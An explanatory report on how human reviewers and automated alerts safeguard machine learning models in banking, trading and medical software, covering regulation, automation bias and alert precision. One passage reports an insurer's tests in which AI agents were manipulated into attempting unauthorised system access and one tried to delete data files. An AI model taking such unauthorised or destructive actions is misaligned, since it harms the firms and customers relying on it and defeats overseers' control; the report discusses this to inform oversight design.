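# Human review and automated alerts as safeguards for machine learning models in regulated industries: what they catch and what they miss

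## How people and alerts check a model in use

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use machine learning models, programs that learn statistical patterns from past records, to score new cases. A score might estimate how likely a borrower is to default, or whether a card payment is fraudulent. Models make mistakes, and conditions change after they are trained, so regulated bodies use two safeguards once a model is in use. People can overrule the model, and automated alerts draw their attention to problems. The safeguards depend on each other, because an alert usually achieves nothing until a person acts on it, and people with thousands of cases to supervise look mostly where the alerts direct them.

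Finance has long experience with both human review and automated alerts. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed current practice in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It found that banks were adopting AI quickly in credit risk work and fraud detection, but more cautiously in front-office functions where a model would make a core financial decision.

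### One loan application and one card payment

Suppose a customer asks a bank for a loan. The bank's software turns the application form, the customer's account history and a credit bureau's file into a row of numbers, the model's inputs. From these the model computes a score, here an estimated probability *p* that the customer will default. The bank then decides whether to lend by comparing the score with a threshold. If the bank would earn €500 on a repaid loan and lose €4,500 on a default, lending is profitable on average only when (1 − *p*) × 500 exceeds *p* × 4,500, so the threshold is 10%.

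A bank can also set two cut-offs. For example, it might approve loans automatically below 6%, decline them automatically above 15%, and send the rest to an underwriter, an employee who reads the file and decides. If the underwriter grants a loan at 13%, where the 10% rule would mean refusal, that is an override, a person's decision that differs from the model's recommendation.

A card payment goes through the same steps in a fraction of a second. When a customer taps a card in a shop abroad, another model scores the payment for fraud, and the bank's rules act on the score before the terminal responds. Most payments go through. A raised score may trigger a soft block, a warning the user can dismiss, for instance by confirming in the bank's app that the payment is genuine. A very high score may trigger a hard block, which the user cannot override. If a score is merely odd, the bank may let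 the payment through and queue it for a fraud analyst to review minutes or hours later.

Each item in that queue is a case alert, a flag the model raises about one case for a person to examine. The underwriter's referrals are also case alerts, as is a hospital warning that a particular patient may be developing sepsis.

Separate software monitors all of the model's scores. Every night, it might compare the share of loan applications in each score band with the share in a reference month, and message the team that maintains the model when the difference exceeds a set limit. That message is a model alert, a flag about the model itself, such as a sign that its inputs or accuracy have changed.

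An analyst who clears a case alert releases one payment, while a risk officer who confirms a model alert may move the threshold, have the model retrained or take it out of service. A normal flow of case alerts is only weak evidence that the model works, but it can look like stronger evidence, which makes the two kinds of alert easy to confuse. A fraud model whose data feed has failed may raise no case alerts, and analysts can mistake the empty queue for a day with little suspicious activity.

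Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make a similar distinction among the people who oversee AI. In real-time oversight, a person corrects a single output, as when a radiologist fixes an error in an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a person watches the system's behaviour across many cases, notices drift and eventually retrains it. In a third layer, compliance, officers enforce regulations and contracts. One person can hold roles in several layers: the radiologist who corrects the report can also tell the developers that such errors keep occurring. If radiologists only correct the reports, the developers don't learn of the errors and can't repair the model. The Financial Stability Board accordingly recommends that firms track overrides and analyse the patterns in them.

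The most useful evidence for the systemic layer is whether the scores turn out to be right, but it arrives late. A borrower may take a year or more to default. The wait between a prediction and the outcome that shows whether it was right is called the label delay. It is shorter for card fraud, since cardholders dispute payments they did not make. Some outcomes are never observed. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it turned away would have, a gap that statisticians call selective labels. Where outcomes are scarce, the Board suggests benchmarking, which means comparing the model's output with that of another model built on different data or methods. It also prefers that firms decide in advance which results are acceptable, which call for investigation and which signal a serious problem. After a poor result, a firm might adjust the outputs, confine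 the model to lower-risk uses, increase human review, or rebuild or retire the model.

### Forms of human oversight

The Board's draft sound practices, published for comment in June 2026, list six common forms of human oversight. Under human-in-the-loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The Board's example is a health insurance claim, where accuracy matters more than speed. The underwriter's middle band of loans also works this way, but the loans above and below it do not. Under human-on-the-loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and steps in when needed. For example, a chatbot handles routine enquiries, and a human agent takes over when the software detects frustration in a customer's messages. Fraud checks on card payments almost have to take this form, because nobody can approve a payment in the time a terminal allows.

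In AI-in-the-loop oversight, software helps the people who oversee a system. For example, staff respond to automated alerts about the system's performance instead of searching for problems themselves. The Board thinks firms may need this as their number of models grows. In human-in-command oversight, managers decide how much autonomy a system has and what guardrails apply to it, rather than overseeing single decisions. The Board has in mind chiefly AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with many steps. A bank might let an agent pay suppliers but require two people to authorise any payment above a certain value.

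A kill switch stops the system or returns it to manual operation. Trading firms can use one to disable an algorithm completely, though the Board also counts gradual versions, in which staff take over one function at a time. The last item on the list is contestability, the customer's right to contest a result. For example, a loan applicant who suspects bias can appeal against a refusal. Of the six, only contestability relies on the person affected by the decision to start the check.

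The final guidance came out on 15 October 2026. CNA reported in *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* that the Board now calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The Board also dropped the draft's advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees".

A firm can adopt any of these forms and still have very little oversight. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, describes an example from policing. In 2017, Durham Constabulary in England introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The Supervisor treats these decisions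 as in effect automated.

Frequent agreement with a tool does not prove that reviewers defer to it. Reviewers who use an accurate tool will agree with it most of the time, and should. Deference shows only in what they do when the tool is wrong. The Financial Stability Board partly addresses this problem by suggesting that firms investigate reviewers who approve everything without change, as well as those who override so often that something must be wrong with the system. Either pattern is a reason to investigate, but neither shows whether the reviewer or the tool was right.

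Gaube and colleagues break the reviewer's job into conditions that a firm can check one by one. The relevant information must reach the reviewer, who must notice it and read it correctly. The reviewer then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention must still be possible in the time left. The underwriter in the example may meet all these conditions for the file under review and still fail the first one for the model as a whole, because a single file doesn't show how the model treats everyone else.

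The two cut-offs create another gap because the underwriter sees only applications that the model has scored as doubtful. If the model gives a bad risk a score of 2%, the loan goes out without anyone reading the file. The European Data Protection Supervisor lists the belief that systems will hand over difficult cases among the common wrong assumptions about oversight. For a welfare system, it proposes sending a case to an official whenever the records conflict, for instance when income data contradict the income that the claimant declared. This rule does not depend on the model's confidence, but somebody has to think of the conflict in advance.

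### Six kinds of failure

What a reviewer or an alert can catch depends on how the model is going wrong. Six kinds of failure cover most of the ground, and the bank can meet all of them:

- An isolated error on one case: the model gives a reliable applicant a high default score because she has just returned from ten years abroad and has almost no credit history at home.
- A systematic error against a group: the model rates self-employed applicants a few points riskier than they turn out to be.
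- A broken input or software fault: after an update, one data feed delivers incomes in cents where the model expects euros, and every applicant looks rich.
- Input drift, a change in the kind of cases the model receives: the bank begins to advertise to students, and a model built on the records of middle-aged borrowers now scores mostly people of twenty.
- Concept drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, so that the same input now means something else: interest rates rise, and a level of debt that borrowers used to carry comfortably becomes a sign of trouble.
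- Activity the model never sees: fraudsters move stolen money through a payment channel that the bank never connected to its fraud model.

An underwriter is well placed to catch an isolated error, because they can telephone the applicant and learn about the years abroad. An error that affects a whole group is much harder to spot when reviewing individual cases. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm, based on schools' past results, to standardise pupils' grades. The European Data Protection Supervisor reports that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and that the effect fell disproportionately on disadvantaged students. A teacher looking at one pupil's grade would have seen a disappointing result, which is common every year, while the pattern was visible in the totals. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator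 applied the algorithm.

Input drift and concept drift need different monitors. Input drift changes P(*x*), the mix of cases that arrive, where *x* is a case's inputs. Concept drift changes P(*y* | *x*), the probability of outcome *y* for a given case. A fixed model computes its score from *x* alone, so if P(*x*) doesn't change, the distribution of scores doesn't either, however inaccurate the scores have become. A monitor that compares score bands can therefore detect the new student customers, but it will miss higher interest rates making the same debt riskier, unless the higher rates also change who applies. To detect pure concept drift, the bank needs outcomes, and because of the label delay, it will have made many more bad loans by the time it has them. Input drift can also be harmless. If the model scores students accurately, someone will spend a morning investigating the alert unnecessarily.

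Neither kind of alert can detect activity that never reaches the model. The model cannot flag a payment it does not score, and the monitor has no data from which to compute a change. The bank has to hear of such activity from a customer, the police, an auditor, or a member of staff who wonders why a channel is so quiet.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and alert fatigue

Psychologists described the problems with human monitoring in control rooms and cockpits well before banks asked staff to supervise machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial process plants, Bainbridge (1983) observed that engineers automate because they think operators are unreliable, yet leave operators to monitor the machine and do the tasks nobody knew how to automate. Citing vigilance studies dating back to 1950, she argued that even highly motivated people cannot effectively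 watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Automatic alarms are therefore needed, but she asked who would notice when an alarm failed. She added that having operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Her second argument bears more directly on lending. If a firm installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no good standard for checking its decisions as they are made, and can judge only whether they look broadly acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. The missing standard is a problem for both an underwriter and a person who waits for a rare model alert, but the half-hour limit fits the underwriter less well, because an underwriter has a new file to read every few minutes.

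Automation bias means following a system's wrong advice (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the system did not report it (an error of omission). The classic experiment, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same study in detail. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The students knew that the aid could err and that the gauges never did. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for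 students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

Two other results complicate the explanation that people simply trust machines too much. The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. The group with the aid also did better over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, but the aid did harm in just the cases where a human check was supposed to matter. *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), in the trade magazine Aviation Today, treated the experiment as a warning about cockpit design.

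Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments up to that time and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training does not prevent it. They attributed complacency, the related habit of checking too little, to competing demands on attention. It appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. If this is right, a bank that trains its reviewers on the dangers of automation bias and then gives them a longer queue has probably made the problem worse. Measuring the size of the effect among professionals who work with present-day models requires newer experiments.

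Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a system's advice when it is better than one's own judgement. People behaved this way long before the term existed. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She linked this to skill and status, since a job reduced to monitoring is boring but carries responsibility, and it gives the operator no chance to practise. She also cited a study in which performance fell when operators had computer assistance, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse". A reviewer cannot tell from an override in a loan file alone whether it was a good catch or a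 case of disuse. The loan's outcome could show which it was, but there is no outcome to check if the underwriter refused the loan.

Alert fatigue is declining attention to alerts because most of them prove false or trivial. The problem goes back to control room alarm panels. Bainbridge held that operators need alarms to notice rare events quickly, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", but warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights confuses them. Fraud analysts are also prone to fatigue, since fraud is so rare that most case alerts can be false even when the model is good. Model alerts have the same effect if the monitor fires at every harmless shift in the inputs. Like an error of omission, fatigue leaves a problem unexamined, but in this case the system did report the problem and the tired analyst ignored it. The two are hard to treat together because cutting the number of alerts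 relieves the analyst but leaves more cases in which the analyst has only the absence of an alert to go on.

Each kind of evidence about these safeguards has limits. Rules set out what firms must do and surveys record what firms say they do, but neither counts the errors caught. Probability theory can be used to calculate how many alerts will be false, given assumptions about the model and the cases. Tests of monitors measure how well they detect the failures that researchers thought to simulate. In laboratory studies, researchers know which advice was wrong and can isolate the reviewer's effect, though the setting is less realistic. Lending records cover decisions by real staff with real money at stake, but lack outcomes for the loans they refused. Alert logs record how people responded to alerts, but seldom what the system missed. Enforcement orders and accident reports describe failures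 that got through and omit those that somebody stopped in time.

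## What regulators require and what firms say they do

Regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union give similar descriptions of a good human reviewer, as someone who understands the system and has the authority and time to depart from its output. They differ on whether a firm must provide such a reviewer. EU law carries fines, while most US guidance on bank models is voluntary. Several regimes also lighten a firm's duties when a person takes part in the decision, which gives the firm a reason to appoint a reviewer even if the reviewer can do little.

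### Bank models in the United States

For fifteen years American banks managed their models under SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in April 2011. Banks had to record why staff overrode a model's output (ignored, altered or reversed it) and track how those cases turned out. The letter treated frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved the results, as a sign that the model probably needed rebuilding.

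This kind of tracking can test decisions to lend against the model's recommendation, but not decisions to refuse. Suppose underwriters lend to 200 applicants whom the model gave a 13% chance of default, above the bank's 10% threshold. If only 14 default, rather than the predicted 26, the underwriters probably have information about these customers that the model lacks. If the underwriters also refuse 200 applicants who scored 8%, the bank can't run the same check because it never sees whether those applicants would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels.

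On 17 April 2026 the agencies withdrew the 2011 letter. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced both that letter and a 2021 statement on models that banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering law. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) joined in issuing the new guidance. The OCC's bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded the handbook that OCC examiners had used and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

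The new guidance still covers testing, validation and monitoring. Validation includes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what happened. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. A loan-scoring model fits that definition, but a rule that blocks every payment above a fixed amount does not. The nightly comparison of score bands that a bank depends on to learn that its model has gone wrong might also fall outside the definition, because it is simple arithmetic.

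The OCC describes the guidance as neither enforceable nor prescriptive, and says banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. Examiners therefore cannot object merely because a bank monitors its models differently from the guidance, but they can still object to an unsafe or unlawful loan. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many or complex models may also need it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked the three agencies to reverse policy changes that limit examiners' enforcement powers, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

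The agencies also left out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, because they considered both new and fast-changing. They promised to ask the public "in the near future" how model risk management should apply to AI. In May, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) still described that request as a plan, and there is no clear sign that it has appeared since. The FDIC issued a request that mentions agentic AI, but FedScoop reports that it concerns examinations of banks' information technology.

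### Oversight of AI agents in finance

The OCC (2026) filled part of the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners that covers lending decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order, but the term covers the same technologies. The OCC disclosed that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

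The main idea of the OCC's framework is that controls should grow with the harm a system could do, however simple or advanced the system is. The OCC's example is a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The framework defines human-on-the-loop oversight as active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A manager who reads a monthly report on an agent's payments would not meet that definition, because the payments would already have been made.

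Examiners may sort uses of AI into four tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors:

- the consequences of the decision
- whether anyone can reverse it
- the effect on customers or finances
- the system's autonomy
- the sensitivity of the data
- explainability
- provenance, meaning where the system comes from

Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the top tier, "critical", and AI-assisted underwriting in the next, "high". The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* adds that the OCC prescribes no scoring formula and attaches no fixed controls to a tier. According to the same article, examiners are likely to look closely at systems that release fraud holds.

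A bank could therefore move an AI lending agent from "critical" to "high" by placing an underwriter between the agent and the customer. The lower rating makes sense if the underwriter catches some of the agent's mistakes, but if the underwriter approves everything, the customer faces the same risk and the bank faces less scrutiny. Steptoe warns that designating a reviewer may not be enough, and that examiners may consider whether staff have the information, authority and practical ability to step in. Examiners would need evidence from the bank to judge that, but the framework does not require the bank to collect it.

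The framework gives more guidance on monitoring. Banks usually validate a model before they use it and again at intervals. Steptoe notes that this may not be enough for an agent, because a new prompt or a vendor's update can change its behaviour between validations. An agent may also take unauthorised actions while running normally, which a monitor that checks only whether the software is running would miss. Morrison Foerster reports that monitoring may need to cover rare but harmful events as well as average performance.

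Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes how a bank may write down an agent's purpose in terms that staff can test, and treat any action outside that purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. This could shorten the wait for evidence. If a customer service agent may answer enquiries and book appointments but not waive fees, a monitor can detect a waived fee in the log at once, without anyone having to decide whether the customer deserved it or wait a year for an outcome. However, an agent can still do a lot of damage inside its permitted scope, for example by giving customers wrong answers about interest rates.

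The OCC worded nearly all of this as things a bank "may" or "could" do. It created no new requirements and, according to Steptoe, does not expect banks to measure themselves against the framework. State banking supervisors issued their own examiners' framework in September 2026. Supervisors can still put pressure on banks by asking questions. In October, a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), described the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve questioning banks about the limits on their agents. They asked who monitors and approves agents' actions, whether the bank can trace each decision afterwards, and how it would shut an agent down.

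The Financial Stability Board published its final guidance in the same month. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the 12 practices, all of them voluntary. Performance management and human oversight are the two that most directly concern models in use. After the June consultation, the Board added material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. Its report describes a large life insurer that tested its AI agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

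The June draft already suggested human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the scope staff first gave the agent. The Board's main addition on oversight builds on this by calling for risk-based approval triggers. For an agent that pays suppliers, a bank might set triggers for payments above €10,000, for any new payee, and for any change to a supplier's bank details. These triggers would send most large frauds to a person before payment. They would not stop an agent that pays the same €900 invoice forty times, unless the bank also counts payments. The draft therefore recommended keeping audit trails of agents' transactions and monitoring the tools and records an agent uses, since an agent that starts reading customer files it doesn't need may be drifting from its task.

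The Board's reasons for dropping the phrase "synthetic employees" also bear on how firms should set triggers. CNA reports that the new wording calls on firms to recognise that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes a warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A manager can reasonably give a reliable employee more freedom after a good year, but a good year is weaker evidence for an agent that has since been connected to the payment system. A sensible trigger would therefore also fire whenever the agent's tools or permissions change.

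### Britain and the European Union

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, published SS1/23, its supervisory statement on model risk, in May 2023. The statement took effect a year later for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The statement's five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and mitigants. Mitigants include adjusting a model's output and restricting its use when monitoring shows that it performs badly.

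SS1/23 defines a model more broadly than the American guidance does, because the output may be qualitative as well as quantitative. A language model that summarises a borrower's accounts could therefore fall within the definition. A supervisory statement records what supervisors expect. It is not a law, and the Authority cannot fine a bank simply for breaching it, but unlike the OCC, the Authority has not promised that banks can depart from the text without criticism.

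The EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud, so the requirement covers the underwriter's loan model but not the card fraud model. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

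Article 14 of the Act concerns the design of the system. The provider, meaning the company that develops it, must build it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. In proportion to the risk, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
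- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The ability to stop the system is much easier to provide than awareness of automation bias, because a developer can build and test a stop button. Awareness may also not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training does not prevent the bias. Stopping the system and overriding a single decision are also jobs for different people. An underwriter can refuse to follow the score on one file but is unlikely to have the authority to halt lending across the bank.

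Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, follow the instructions for use, and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet the general monitoring duty by complying with existing financial rules on internal governance, so the Act may do little to change how a well-run bank monitors its loan model. Breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

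Article 22 of the EU's older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the customer can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In the two-cut-off system, the automatic refusals above 15% clearly fall under this article, so the bank needs one of the exceptions to make them.

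The legal position of the middle band, where an underwriter decides, is less clear. Privacy regulators' guidelines on Article 22 require human involvement that is more than a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case where a lender had refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because the lender would lack the information needed to explain the score and the bureau would not count as the decision-maker.

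The ruling makes it harder for a company to escape Article 22 by adding a clerk at the end of the process. But frequent agreement with a score is weak evidence of careless review. A bank worried about the ruling could tell its underwriters to depart from the score more often, which would make their involvement look more substantial but might make their decisions worse. The ruling concerned a score from an outside bureau, and it is less certain how far it applies to a bank's own score.

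### Trading systems and medical software

In securities trading, regulators rely much less on human judgement about each decision. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to automatically reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. More detailed EU technical standards, which took effect with the MiFID II trading law in 2018, require firms' systems to block orders that are too large or too far from the market price, and to limit the number of messages they send to an exchange. After a set number of repeated executions of the same strategy, the system must shut itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

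These limits block orders outright. The EU standards let a firm submit a blocked order only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, and only if the risk management function verifies it and a designated person authorises it. Overriding a limit therefore requires a second person's agreement, which an underwriter overruling a loan score often doesn't need.

The EU standards also require a kill function that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Real-time alerts must reach the monitoring staff within five seconds of the triggering event. A program that sends 100 orders a second can send 500 in that time, and more while the staff work out what the alert means. The kill function doesn't reverse completed trades, so preset limits are the main protection against a sudden software fault. They offer little protection against a strategy that loses a small amount on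 every reasonably sized order, because each order is within the limits. A person, or a monitor that tracks profits, has to detect those losses.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes almost the opposite approach to some medical software. Software that advises a clinician is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets conditions that Congress set in 2016. Among other things, it must not analyse medical images, and the clinician must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA argued in its 2022 guidance that clinicians who must act urgently lack the time for such a review, which leaves software that warns of sepsis under regulation. The agency relaxed the guidance in January 2026, for instance for software that offers a single recommendation because only one option makes clinical sense.

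The FDA tests whether clinicians can check the advice, not whether they do, so a screen that lists the patient's measurements and the relevant guideline could pass even if doctors at a busy clinic accept every recommendation within seconds. As with the OCC's tiers and Article 22, the presence of a person who could intervene reduces the regulatory burden. The FDA's treatment of urgent decisions usefully limits this, because regulators can observe a shortage of time without knowing what the doctor is thinking.

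### What firms say about their own safeguards

In 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked British financial firms about their use of AI. The firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some degree of automated decision-making. About a quarter of those could make a range of decisions on their own but involved people in critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

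The 2% figure counts uses rather than decisions, so it does not show what share of decisions people make. A fraud model that scores ten million payments a day counts as one use, and so does a tool that helps one team prepare a monthly report. Firms also classified their own degree of automation. A bank whose underwriters follow a score in 99% of cases could truthfully report that people make the decisions, though a court applying the SCHUFA ruling might disagree.

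In the same survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, often because an outside supplier had built them, and 34% said they understood them completely. This answer is more informative than the one on autonomy, because firms have little reason to exaggerate their ignorance to a regulator. Partial understanding is also a practical obstacle to Article 14, because a firm that doesn't fully understand a system's limits can't explain them to the person who oversees it.

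Agents have spread since then. In June 2026, TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reported a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of financial sector respondents were using agentic AI. Of all respondents, 29% were piloting it and 23% had gone further, so more than half of the adopters had little experience of overseeing agents at full scale. The question was about adoption, so the figures do not show how many of these firms had set approval triggers or tested a kill switch. Khaleej Times reported that Michael Woodbridge, a cybersecurity partner at the accounting firm Grant Thornton, told Reuters that adoption often outpaces firms' ability to put controls in place. Woodbridge sees many firms, but he has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells advice on controls.

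Firms' accounts of particular projects can be more convincing than percentages because they include results. The Financial Stability Board's draft describes a large international bank that developed a machine learning model for its trading business and expected it to outperform the existing model. In tests the new model did not consistently do so, and its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. The safeguard worked as intended, but it did so before the model went into use, when the bank had time to compare the two models on the same data. The bank also agreed to share this case, and a bank whose reviewers had approved a faulty model for a year would be less likely to do so.

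Self-reports are also less reliable because firms know that supervisors read the answers, and because the person who completes the questionnaire usually works at head office, where staff know the policy better than they know what underwriters do in practice. A more serious weakness is that a firm can report in good faith that a human reviews every case without knowing how many errors the reviewer catches. To find out, it would need another way to identify the errors.

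### Whether a required reviewer protects anyone

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Some prohibited decisions made solely by a machine, some required that officials be free to depart from the algorithm, and some required meaningful human involvement. Green found that all of them relied on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He reads the experimental evidence as suggesting that they mostly cannot.

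Green's second criticism is that if reviewers cannot catch the errors, the requirement makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable without repairing it. Agencies and vendors can then blame the official who signed the decision, who had little power to control the system. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, had earlier called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Green would shift the burden to the agency, which would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the plan, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval.

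Green wrote about governments. A bank differs because it has a financial reason to want reviewers who catch bad loans, each of which loses it €4,500 in the example above. Its reason to catch wrongful refusals is much weaker, because each one costs it €500 in missed profit and most of the harm falls on the applicant. Green's objection therefore applies to banks most strongly where customers bear the harm from an error, as they also do when a fraud system wrongly freezes an account.

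In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board distinguished meaningful oversight, in which people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, from nominal oversight, which exists only to satisfy a requirement. It recommended that firms assess whether their overseers are effective, reward them for the quality of their decisions, and have staff who did not build a system monitor it. It also held that institutions and individuals remain ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. In the United States, as Morrison Foerster notes, a bank's legal obligations stay the same when it uses AI, so a bank cannot transfer its liability to a reviewer. It can still discipline the reviewer, who may have had only ninety seconds to review the file.

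The two positions differ on what should happen if human oversight fails its test. Green would not let the agency rely on it, and the agency might have to drop the algorithm. The Financial Stability Board's remedies for a poorly performing model include more human review, which rests on an assumption Green disputes, that extra human attention catches errors. Another of the Board's remedies, confining the model to lower-risk uses, would work even if Green is right about reviewers.

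No regulator has yet set a pass mark for human reviewers. A firm could test its underwriters by adding files with known errors to their normal work and counting how many they catch. It would have to choose the errors carefully, because a reviewer who spots a misplaced decimal point may still miss a small, consistent bias against the self-employed. It would also have to decide how many catches are enough, which depends partly on how often the model errs and how many correct decisions the reviewer wrongly changes.

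## What probability theory predicts about alerts and reviewers

Before running any tests, a firm can estimate how many errors its alerts and reviewers should catch. The calculations need only a few numbers, but they depend on assumptions about how models and people behave, and these assumptions often fail under working conditions.

### Why most alerts are false

The share of case alerts that turn out to be true depends on three quantities. The base rate *b* is the share of all cases that truly are what the alert looks for. The sensitivity *s* is the share of those true cases that raise an alert, and the false alarm rate *f* is the share of harmless cases that raise one. Among *N* cases, *Nb* are true and *Nbs* of them raise an alert. The other *N*(1 − *b*) are harmless, and *N*(1 − *b*)*f* of them raise an alert too. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the precision:

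precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If a bank processes 1,000,000 card payments a day and 0.1% are suspicious, a fraud model with a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2% flags 900 of the 1,000 suspicious payments and misses 100. It also flags 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 900 / 20,880, or 4.3%, so analysts read about 22 false alerts for every true one.

This happens because harmless payments outnumber suspicious ones by 999 to 1, so even a small false alarm rate produces many false alerts. Catching every suspicious payment would raise precision only to 4.8%, whereas halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 8.3%. For half the alerts to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

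Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. In his example, a small site logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from intruders. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, its false alarm rate must be 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be true. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are true, and he expected the security officer to have stopped caring about alerts at that rate. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, reached the same conclusion about cars. Even with good sensors and algorithms, only a small proportion of warnings would precede a collision because collisions are so rare, and drivers dislike false warnings.

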